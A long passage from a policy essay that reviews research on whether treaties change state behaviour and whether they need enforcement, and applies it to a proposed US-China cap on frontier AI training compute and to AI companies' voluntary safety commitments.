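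China comes closest to licensing. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services can shape opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Officials may also inspect a provider and ask about its training data and methods. The measures do not apply to research that a company never offers to the public, although officials can probably learn a good deal about it through informal pressure.

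None of these rules requires a company to ask permission before starting a training run. Most also take effect around a model's release, whereas a treaty meant to slow an AI race would have to cover models that laboratories build but do not release.

A government would not learn everything from access alone. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it. A treaty partner would have received only the published version, from which Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

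The United States or China could perhaps plead incapacity for a year or so after signing, while new laws passed and inspectors learned the work. After that, the plea would be hard to believe. Both governments can write disclosure laws and hire engineers, and the fate of California's audits suggests that the obstacle is political, much as it was with Norway's nitrogen oxides.

The plea of weak capacity is more convincing from a country that rents out data centres to foreign developers. Its officials may know how much electricity a building uses but not whether the customer is training a model or running an existing one. There will be more such countries as methods improve, because a model that took 10^26 operations to train at signing would need about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later if the requirement fell sixfold each year. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) recognises the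 same problem within the state, noting that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

### Remedies for each problem

Unclear terms and outdated limits would cause problems for the leading AI states, while weak capacity would mainly affect other states. Training and equipping inspectors would help a small country with rented data centres, but it would do little to resolve a disagreement between the United States and China over synthetic data.

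The parties could set up a technical body to interpret and revise the cap. Domestic law offers several examples. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had an agency update its definition of a covered model every year. An early draft of SB 53 gave the state's attorney general a similar power over the definition of a large developer, according to a California Assembly analysis. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its compute threshold as algorithms improve. Among treaties, the Montreal Protocol allows a two-thirds majority, if consensus fails, to tighten existing controls for every party without a new round of ratification.

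Requiring governments to give notice would help the body. Each government could report any planned run above, say, a tenth of the cap, with a separate figure for each kind of computing. The parties could then recalculate the total under whichever definition they settled on. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something similar for companies, which would log all their computing by type of work. Early notice would also help distinguish confusion from evasion, since a government that explains its reading before the run gives the others a chance to object. But the log would have to be accurate, and Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat.

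A count of computing operations doesn't show by itself whether a model is dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even perfect proof that a developer stayed under a limit doesn't show whether the limit serves its purpose. Shared testing methods would let the technical body measure how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute. Anthropic has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories and judging models by their capabilities once finished, their ability to evade monitoring and their part in building new AI. The two countries would first have to agree on the tests, because a model's score depends on the questions and on the tools and time it receives. Researchers from both countries have at least begun this work, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines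 how to turn broad safety goals into claims that the other side can check.

The technical body's hardest task would be lowering the cap. In a treaty between two powers, each would probably insist on a veto, and the power with the more efficient training methods would gain most from keeping an outdated cap. Negotiators could reduce this problem by scheduling cuts in the treaty, so that the cap falls unless both governments agree to hold it steady.

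## Why the enforcement school thinks deep treaties need punishment

The managerial remedies work best when every party wants the treaty to succeed. Managerial scholars see reason to expect this because states mostly comply with treaties, and other states rarely punish those that do not. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that no one can infer from this pattern how states would behave under a more demanding treaty.

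### The school orchestra

They illustrate the error with an invented story. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals benefit only the music teachers. But she hasn't considered how hard the music was. An orchestra that is short of rehearsal time can avoid embarrassing itself by playing easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

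Governments seldom spend years negotiating terms that they expect the parties to break. They write and join treaties they already meant to follow, so the treaty may not be the reason they comply. Because of this selection effect, if governments avoid any treaty that would need punishment to hold, existing treaties will show high compliance and little punishment even if punishment matters a great deal.

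A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues estimate depth by comparing the treaty's limits with what states were doing when they signed, or with the earlier trend in their behavior. They admit that both estimates are crude.

Some agreements need no enforcement because no state gains by departing from them alone, such as a shared procedure for bank transfers or for emergencies at sea. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, puts the notification of nuclear accidents in the same group. Notification of AI incidents looks similar, although a government might gain by hiding an embarrassing one. Punishment becomes important when all parties gain from joint restraint but each would gain even more by cheating while the others held back. Downs concedes that theory cannot predict how common such situations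 are.

### How much punishment a treaty needs

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two states have a treaty and that each decides every year whether to comply. One state's payoff for the year is:

- T if it cheats while the other complies
- R if both comply
- P if both cheat

Each state does best if it cheats while the other complies, second best if both comply, third best if both cheat, and worst if it complies while the other cheats. If the two states met only once, each would do better to cheat, whatever the other did.

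They can do better if they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose each complies until the other cheats, then stops complying for n years before returning to the treaty. A state that thinks of cheating would gain T − R at once. In each of the n years that follow it would receive P instead of R, and so lose R − P. Losses in the future count for less than gains now, and the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. A loss one year away has the weight d, a loss two years away has the weight d², and so on. The threat therefore deters cheating if

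T − R ≤ (R − P)(d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Here is the calculation for a shallow treaty and a deeper one, with d at 0.95:

| | Shallow treaty | Deeper treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | T = 14, R = 5, P = 1 |
| Gain from cheating, T − R | 2 | 9 |
| Loss in each year of punishment, R − P | 2 | 4 |
| Total discounted loss after one year | 1.90 | 3.80 |
| After two years | 3.71 | 7.41 |
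| After three years | 5.42 | 10.84 |
| Punishment needed | Two years | Three years |

The deeper treaty is better for both states, since each receives 5 a year instead of 3. A violator also loses twice as much in each year of punishment. But the punishment must still last longer, because the gain from cheating is four and a half times as large.

Lengthening the punishment deters cheating only up to a point. When d is 0.95, the sum in the second bracket never passes 19, however many years the punishment lasts. For a less patient government, with d at 0.6, it never passes 1.5. An endless punishment would then still protect the shallow treaty, where a violator would gain 2 from cheating and lose 3 from the punishment, but not the deeper treaty, where it would gain 9 and lose only 6.

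This calculation assumes that the other state notices the breach at once and then carries out its threat. But doing so also hurts the punishing state, which receives P instead of R. Once the breach has happened, both states might prefer to overlook it, and if a state expects that, the threat does little to deter it from violating the treaty.

Downs and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tariffs. In their model, two states would each charge 100 per cent without a treaty. They can agree to equal cuts of any size, and either can cheat a little or a lot. With the discount factor again at 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threat of two periods of punishment. Even the threat of endless punishment can support a cut of at most 37.19 per cent.

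The model has this ceiling because, as tariff cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Without a treaty, each state charges the tariff that suits it best. A state therefore loses almost nothing by cutting its tariff slightly and gains clearly from the other state's cut, so small cuts are easy to sustain. Under the formula in the article's appendix, doubling the cut roughly doubles the benefit at first but quadruples the gain from cheating. The figure of 37.19 per cent depends on the numbers chosen for the model and is not an estimate for real tariffs, but the finding that deeper cuts need heavier punishment is general.

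Punishment need not equal the harm to the victim or copy the offence, as long as it outweighs the gain from cheating. In an example from Downs, a breach that saves a state $20 million in pollution control calls for a larger penalty than one that saves it $2 million. Instead of polluting in return, the other states could charge a fine, withdraw diplomats or halt talks on another subject.

### Treaties that required little

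If the theory is right, most treaties that have held without punishment should be shallow. Downs and colleagues find many such treaties among the arms agreements the United States has signed since 1945. The superpowers kept weapons out of Antarctica, off the seabed and out of orbit when neither had cost-effective plans to put major systems there. In 1972 neither had the technology or the money for the nationwide missile defences that the ABM Treaty prohibited. Improving technology later made that treaty deeper, and American pressure on its terms grew, as the theory would predict.

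The SALT agreements on nuclear missiles also fitted what the two sides already planned. SALT I's freeze let the Soviet Union finish the land-based launchers it was already building, and the agreement allowed both sides more submarine missiles. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads rise by 40 per cent by 1985 and the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

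Later treaties went much further. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. START, signed in 1991, cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and their warheads by 40 per cent. Neither treaty made much provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements with little enforcement clearly exist, but they suspect that these two were shallower than they look, because the cuts seem large only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that soon disappeared. They argue that nobody would measure NATO's achievement by comparing Germany's conduct after the Second World War with its conduct during it.

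That argument fits START better than the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The argument also makes the theory hard to refute, because if a deep treaty holds without punishment, a defender can always suppose that the leaders had changed their minds and wanted the cuts anyway. A fair test would need an estimate of the treaty's depth made before anyone knew whether it would hold.

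Downs and colleagues classify the Montreal Protocol as shallow too. They cite the economist Scott Barrett, who doubted that it had helped the world much more than countries acting separately would have, and James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that polluters were already prepared to make the cuts in CFCs it required. Most of the fall in emissions came before ratification. Downs adds that American producers had by then developed substitutes, which gave large firms such as DuPont a strong reason to lobby for the treaty.

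This charge is more convincing for rich countries in the late 1980s than for the later phase-out in developing countries. The parties created a fund to cover the extra costs of that phase-out, which they would hardly have done if the cuts had cost nothing, and Chinese foam makers later broke the ban to save money. The protocol was therefore deeper for some parties than for others, and deliberate breaches occurred where it was deep. The enforcement school would expect these breaches, but it would not expect exposure and diplomacy to end most of the illegal emissions without sanctions, as they did.

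### Stronger rules, stronger penalties

Downs and colleagues think the best test is to follow one field over time, because penalties should grow along with obligations. Their main example is trade. Members often violated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the postwar decades. The United States restricted sugar imports, for example, and Japan restricted beef and citrus. Few governments said they had misunderstood the rules or were unable to follow them. They were protecting politically influential industries at home.

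GATT panels ruled on such disputes, but either party, including the loser, could veto a panel's report. GATT's members only ever used sanctions once. The Uruguay Round of negotiations, which produced the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, reduced many trade barriers and removed this veto. WTO members now adopt a panel's report unless they all agree to reject it. If the losing state neither withdraws the offending measure nor offers compensation, the WTO permits the winner to retaliate. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper obligations without these changes. They see the same pattern in Europe, where governments gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish breaches as they deepened their union in the 1990s.

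In both histories, governments wanted stronger penalties when they took on larger duties. It is harder to tell whether they needed them, and Downs admits that states could be mistaken. The WTO's penalties have also proved vulnerable. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing state could then stall a ruling by appealing it.

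Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT, and some scholars think this pressure helped persuade other governments to accept the WTO's stricter procedures. Chayes and Chayes are more doubtful, and say that any gain in compliance must be weighed against the damage done when one state bypasses a procedure that all had agreed on. Charnovitz, in *Rethinking WTO Trade Sanctions*, calls trade sanctions a mixed blessing because they strengthen the WTO's rules but reduce the benefits of free trade.

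GATT's penalties may have been weak by design. Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders expected to want to cheat occasionally, for instance when a struggling industry would reward them well for protection during a recession. They therefore preferred penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when the political rewards were large. Technical assistance would not prevent this deliberate non-compliance.

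Fishing agreements had ambitious aims but weak enforcement, and until the 1990s governments often broke them. Eleven international commissions set rules for catches. Counting fish is expensive, but the main violators were often rich states that could have paid for it. They saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while other countries' fleets ignored the rules. Matters improved when coastal states gained control of waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore, because each could then police its own zone. A 1995 deal on North Atlantic fishing added close inspection and stiff fines.

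Downs and colleagues also cite the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on marine pollution that had no meaningful limits on dumping and no way to enforce its few targets. Pollution increased. This is a weaker example, because a plan that required so little would probably have failed even with severe penalties.

### Why tanker owners installed the tanks

Chayes and Chayes treat the separate ballast tanks on oil tankers as a success for rules that inspectors can easily check. The case, which the political scientist Ronald Mitchell studied in more detail, also involved a heavy penalty.

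*International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) compares rules on discharges with rules on equipment. The discharge rules let a captain more than 50 miles from shore release up to 60 litres of oil per mile, but no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity on one ballast voyage. Oil companies supported these limits, and careful captains could save about $17,000 worth of oil on each voyage. The equipment rules required separate tanks for ballast water, which added about $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Most shipping states objected to them.

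Owners installed the tanks almost without exception, even though the earlier discharge limits were cheaper to follow. Under those limits, discharges had been three to more than thirty times the legal amount.

Downs and colleagues emphasise that a port could refuse entry to a ship that lacked the required equipment, or detain it. Each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000 in lost business, far more than a typical fine. At that rate, it would take 250 days for the losses to match the price of the tanks. But the port could hold the ship until it no longer threatened the marine environment, so an owner could not simply accept a few days of delay and continue as before.

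In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell credits these potent and credible sanctions as one of several causes. The equipment rules also made violations easier to see, let governments use existing inspection systems, and prevented violations instead of only deterring them. Because all these changes came together, the case cannot show how well visible equipment would have worked without the threat of detention.

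A state also lost little by detaining one foreign ship in its port, because other ships could carry the oil. Governments can seldom punish each other with so little harm to themselves.

### The case against relying on sanctions

Managerial scholars object that most punishments are far more awkward than this. Sanctions work best against poor or politically weak countries, and only major powers can impose them alone, so Chayes and Chayes consider the legitimacy of sanctions deeply suspect. If strong countries enforce a rule only against weak ones, both may lose respect for it.

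Punishment can also start a quarrel that does more damage than the breach. The violator may retaliate, and the punishing state may later need the violator's support on another matter. Mitchell adds that states often cannot aim their retaliation at the violator alone. If one country overfishes and the others respond by overfishing too, they hurt every country that kept the rules and may barely hurt the violator.

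Chayes and Chayes argue that a state planning a secret breach expects to gain less from it if others are likely to discover it, so transparency might make punishment unnecessary. Downs and colleagues agree that transparency helps, but follow the strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that detection matters because of the reaction it provokes. If the other parties respond to a discovery by resuming the forbidden activity themselves, they are carrying out the punishment in the formula. If they do nothing, the violator keeps whatever it gained.

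A more recent objection is that outside penalties can crowd out the parties' own ways of keeping a deal. Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites some evidence of this from studies of contracts between individuals, but it is less certain that the same happens between governments.

These are good reasons to expect that states will often fail to punish, but they do not show that a deep treaty would hold without punishment. If punishing would harm the punishing states too much for their threats to be credible, the formula implies that states will either avoid deep treaties or break them.

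### Penalties that nobody has to use

In the 1998 article, Downs restates the theory more cautiously, accepting that enforcement is not always necessary or even possible. Most agreements need little of it, and joint problem-solving is often the best way to deal with breaches of these undemanding agreements. But punishment can matter even when it is rare, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. It can also matter when governments settle disputes privately, just as defendants accept plea bargains because they would otherwise face a trial.

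Since counting punishments cannot settle the matter, Downs and two colleagues examined the text of fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify. The other ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

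The result fits the theory, but the study measured depth by how much states' behaviour had changed since signing, which is closer to what a treaty achieved than to what it required. Strong penalties may have produced the changes, or governments that already meant to change may have been more willing to accept strong penalties.

Downs also challenges the managerial account of honest breaches. If negotiators left a term vague because they could not agree on it, asking for clarification will only reopen the dispute. Governments also partly choose their capacity to comply, since they decide how much money and attention to give a treaty, and oversight often improves after a scandal. Norway's long inaction on nitrogen oxides fits this description. Financial assistance to violators may also lead other states to conclude that complying is less urgent than they had thought.

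In the enforcement school's largest concession, Downs and colleagues write that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Such changes help when they leave a state with little to gain by cheating, but they can also work against a treaty. Downs and colleagues thought that cheaper nuclear weapons, for example, were already weakening the effort to stop their spread. They still recommend enforcement because policymakers know little about how to bring about helpful changes on purpose.

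When some states refuse to accept penalties, Downs suggests that the willing states begin with a small, strict agreement and admit others later. Among the fifty environmental agreements, seven had grown in this way, while fourteen had started with wide membership, soft duties and decisions by consensus. The typical strict agreement was 53 per cent deeper than the typical broad one on the researchers' rough scale, and the strict agreements had increased their membership by 308 per cent on average.

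But a small agreement must be worth having before the others join. Downs warns that in security matters an agreement without the reluctant states may accomplish next to nothing. His example is a ban on missile defence research agreed only among developing countries. A limit on frontier AI that left out either the United States or China would have the same weakness.

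## Do treaties change conduct or attract the already willing?

If states mostly join treaties they already meant to follow, as Downs and his colleagues argued, comparing members with non-members cannot show what a treaty does. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, illustrates the problem by imagining doctors who let people choose whether to take a new drug. Sick people take it, hoping for a cure, while healthy people decline it to avoid the side effects. Those who took the drug will probably look less healthy than those who declined it, even if the drug helped them.

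The states that join a treaty are usually those already willing to comply, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is. Medical researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. Nobody can randomly assign treaties to states, so political scientists have to use statistics to separate a treaty's effect from the selection of states that join it. They have done this most thoroughly for one rule about money.

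### The dispute over currency restrictions

The rule, Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), requires governments that accept it to let people make ordinary payments abroad. For example, if an importer owes money to a foreign supplier, the authorities must make the foreign currency available. Governments are tempted to restrict such payments when foreign currency runs short. New members may keep their existing restrictions and accept Article VIII whenever they like, but they can never withdraw their acceptance. The IMF gives no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach, so any effect should come mainly from the commitment itself.

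*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) argues that governments accept Article VIII to convince traders and investors that they will stay open, and that breaking the promise later would damage their reputation. Simmons used data on 133 countries and adjusted for growth, the balance of payments, swings in the prices of traded goods and other economic conditions. A country that had not accepted Article VIII had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 per cent for a similar country that had accepted it. This gap of 18 percentage points widened to about 27 points when two years had passed since a country's last restriction, and disappeared after six years.

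Von Stein used the same data, which cover 1967 to 1997, to examine what countries did before they signed. In the four years before acceptance, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF contributed to this pattern because it usually pressed countries to remove their restrictions first and urged them to accept Article VIII only once they had largely done so.

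Von Stein doubts that the treaty caused this early change by leading countries to reform in anticipation of signing. Restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which is odd if governments were protecting a new reputation. Countries that eventually signed had also restricted payments less than those that never did, even long before they signed.

Von Stein suspected a hidden cause, such as a government's belief in open markets, which would make it both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. The statistical model has this form:

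Tendency to sign = measured conditions + u

Tendency to restrict = measured conditions + e

The terms u and e stand for everything the researcher cannot measure, and signatories and non-signatories each have their own equation for restrictions. If u and e are unrelated, an ordinary comparison that adjusts for the measured conditions is fair. If a high u tends to come with a low e, the comparison mistakes the effect of a government's existing enthusiasm for an effect of the treaty. Von Stein estimated the correlation among signatories at −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. After adjusting for it, she found that acceptance lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points soon after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing later. On this account, Article VIII mainly screens governments. Accepting it takes enough effort to deter unwilling governments, so markets learn which ones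 are willing, but the commitment does little to stop a government that changes its mind from restoring restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A willing government may still meet a crisis it did not foresee, and having signed may then make it try harder to avoid restrictions. They also noted that von Stein had changed several parts of the original model together, including how it handled the passage of time. They reran von Stein's model with the correlation between u and e set to zero, and found that allowing for selection reduced the effect only from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year after a country's last restriction, and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. The 12.9 is von Stein's figure of 13, so most of the drop from 27 came from other modelling choices. They also found that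 one variable in von Stein's signing equation marked the years after signature and so predicted signature perfectly, which prevents a model of this kind from giving reliable estimates.

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each country that signed with a very similar one that did not. They compared six-year periods covering the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. The countries in each pair had the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. To capture political will, they also took account of whether a country was democratic, belonged to GATT and let capital move freely across its borders. They found partners for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matched partners, with a 95 per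 cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

That interval is wide enough to be consistent with either a slight effect or an enormous one. The matched signatories were also unusual. In one typical set of pairs, 66 per cent still had restrictions in the year before signing, far more than among signatories as a whole. Since the IMF generally did not let a country sign while it had restrictions, part of the fall may reflect countries removing them in order to sign, rather than a lasting constraint. Simmons and Hopkins also acknowledge that matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure.

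Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, returned to the dispute with a model that, like von Stein's, allows for hidden causes, but does not fix in advance how u and e are related. They tried 17 forms of that relationship and kept the one that fitted best. They first tested the method on simulated data with a known effect and a hidden cause. Matching missed the true effect by at least 41 per cent, and the flexible model by at most 7 per cent. This was a hard test for matching, because matching cannot account for hidden causes.

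On the real data, Braumoeller and colleagues estimated that acceptance lowered the chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points among signatories, and that the effect lasted about a decade. They estimated that signing would have lowered it by 10.5 points among non-signatories. They take this difference as evidence of screening, because the states that stayed out had more to change. They conclude that the treaty both constrains states, as Simmons argued, and screens them, as von Stein argued.

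| Method | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for measured conditions (2000) | 18 points overall, 27 at most |
| Allowing for hidden causes (2005) | 13 points at first, then almost none |
| Matching similar countries (2005) | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Allowing for hidden causes more flexibly (2018) | 6 points among signatories, for about a decade |

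All four methods find some effect, so Article VIII did more than attract the already willing. But the raw figures greatly overstate its effect. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years in the data and other countries in 76 per cent, a gap of 50 points. On the 2018 estimate, the treaty caused only about an eighth of this gap.

### What 224 studies add up to

Article VIII is a single rule in a field where markets can punish a government that misbehaves. In 2022, a team led by the global health lawyer Steven Hoffman reviewed 224 statistical studies of treaties across several fields and pooled the 82 of higher quality. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security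 had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. For instance, the studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

Outside trade and finance, the team tested four features that negotiators can write into a treaty. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only feature that showed promise. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published protocol, shows that it planned to examine enforcement before it saw any results.

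These results support the enforcement school less than they appear to, because governments that already meant to change may accept penalties more easily. The correlation that Downs found across fifty environmental agreements has the same weakness.

Hoffman reports that studies found the largest changes when they measured a treaty's effect from its signing, much smaller ones when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from its entry into force. The team infers that treaties work mainly through socialization, in which governments take on one another's expectations while they negotiate and sign. The IMF data suggest an explanation that gives treaties less credit. If states reform shortly before they sign, a study that starts at signing will attribute some of that change to the treaty, while a study that starts later will miss it.

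The findings also call for caution because the team combined the studies by converting each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly a result differs from zero. A small effect in a large body of data can have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in a small one. Economists have decades of yearly trade figures for most countries, and researchers on security treaties have nothing comparable, so better data may explain part of trade treaties' lead.

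Pooling the results of many studies cannot repair faults in the original studies. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, show how common those faults may be. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies on subjects with little connection to trade, such as torture and literacy, and added a variable to each for whether a country belonged to GATT or the WTO. Like a placebo, membership should have had no effect. It would have appeared to matter in about 10 per cent of the analyses by chance alone, but it appeared to matter in 34 per cent.

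Trade might affect literacy or health in some unknown way, so Chaudoin and colleagues repeated the test with a treaty on trade in endangered species. They again found far too many effects. For example, the treaty appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1 per cent and the probability of political instability by 43 per cent. The usual statistical remedies did not lower the rate of false findings, and some raised it. Since stable, cooperative countries tend to join treaties of all kinds, much of what researchers have credited to treaties, including trade treaties, may be due to the characteristics of the countries that join.

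After talks on a UN plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater reached an equally negative verdict in the journal *Nature*, arguing that most environmental treaties have been ineffective and have let the problems they address grow. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* quotes their term for this, "institutional paralysis". Their verdict is an expert judgement rather than a new statistical estimate, and the problems might have grown faster without the treaties.

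### Treaties that states often break

Selection makes treaties look more effective than they are, but judging them by compliance can understate their effect. For example, a state that breaks a strict cap on compute may still cut back more than one that keeps to a loose cap.

Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, thinks much of international law may have a large effect even though states often breach it. Some governments join a treaty knowing that their country will fall short, because they want it to put outside pressure on their successors. A later government that dislikes the treaty may comply poorly but still behave better than it would have without it. Many environmental treaties also encourage effort, by helping states that try but fail to comply and penalising only those that flout the rules. Meyer adds that some apparent breaches are bargaining moves by states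 that accept the treaty but want a different reading of it.

The same article gives Russia's compliance with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as an example of the opposite case. The treaty measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Soviet industry had collapsed since then, so Russia's emissions had already fallen far below that level by the time it ratified, and it could comply without doing anything.

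Meyer's argument is a useful corrective, but it does not mean that every broken treaty improved conduct. The claim that a violator would have behaved even worse without the treaty needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that a treaty caused good behavior. The argument also fits pollution better than decisive weapons, as does Chayes and Chayes's comparison with speed limits.

### Why these methods fail for security treaties

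The IMF data contain 3,100 yearly observations, and countries accepted Article VIII at many different dates. The IMF also publishes each country's restrictions, so researchers can see who complied. A treaty between two nuclear powers does not provide comparable data. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on the same day, and no third superpower stayed out to serve as a comparison. Each side's restraint also depended on the other's, so the two countries are not independent cases. Any undetected cheating would also be missing from the data.

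Treaties with many members are hard to assess for a different reason. Almost every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan are among the few that never joined, largely because they wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, which they later did. They resemble the healthy people in von Stein's example who avoid the drug. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore exaggerate the treaty's effect.

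The finding that security treaties have no measurable effect is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular arms agreement worked. Hoffman's team considered only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes SALT I and would exclude an agreement on AI between the United States and China alone. The best available evidence of such an agreement's effect would probably be the plans each government and its companies had made before the talks began, such as budgets and chip orders. These plans could mislead, because a government that expects to negotiate has a reason to inflate them.

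Screening might still be useful in an agreement on AI. If states had to open their largest data centres to inspectors before they could join, a government that planned to cheat might stay away, and the others would learn something from its absence. But von Stein's estimates suggest that a commitment restrains a government only weakly once the conditions that led it to sign have changed. Those conditions could change within months in AI, for example if one side came to believe that a new training method would let it win the race.

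### What AI companies did with their promises

No state has yet been bound by a limit on frontier AI, so the nearest evidence comes from companies' voluntary promises to governments. In 2023 leading developers promised the White House, among other things, to test and secure their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent.

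The researchers attribute part of the uncertainty to the promises, which were often vague and included no system for monitoring. They could also count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that tested its models and said nothing would score the same on testing as one that ran no tests. The scores also measure compliance, not whether the promises changed what companies did. The companies in the Forum may have scored well because they already cared about safety, or had more staff to write reports, and would have done much the same without the promises to the White House.

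It is also unclear whether a later promise, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, changed what companies did. They undertook to publish frameworks stating which risks they would watch for and how they would respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. This is weak evidence that the promise changed their conduct, because the first policy of this kind dates from September 2023, before the summit, and publishing a document takes little effort. Stelling (2025) graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found it hard to tell from them whether companies had kept their commitments. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored only 51 per cent, and the median score was just over a third of that.

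Some of the promises have since weakened. An outside review found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to WFAE's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* blames investors, arguing that even a company that initially cares about safety must pursue profit to raise the money it needs to stay at the frontier. If so, the companies resemble the states that von Stein describes, which keep a commitment while it suits them. The comparison is loose because a company may rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, while a state that wants a weaker treaty has to persuade the other parties or openly withdraw.

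The newest promise may provide better evidence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (30 September 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan that includes independent audits. If the auditors publish their findings, researchers will no longer have to rely on companies' own disclosures. Researchers will still lack a comparison group, because the signatories include most of the leading American developers.

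## What racing does to the incentive to comply

Past treaties and company promises offer little evidence of how the United States and China would behave under a limit on frontier AI, so researchers have used game theory to work out the incentives. They disagree about which game best describes the two states' situation, and the answer affects how much punishment a treaty would need.

### Three candidate games

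People who want the United States to race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs this view before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing expect AGI to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes him calling the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful".

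*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the same view as a formula. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a number for how intense the rivalry is. Under this formula, a state that slows down for safety while its rival continues always becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out any disaster that would hurt both states, so the argument is largely circular.

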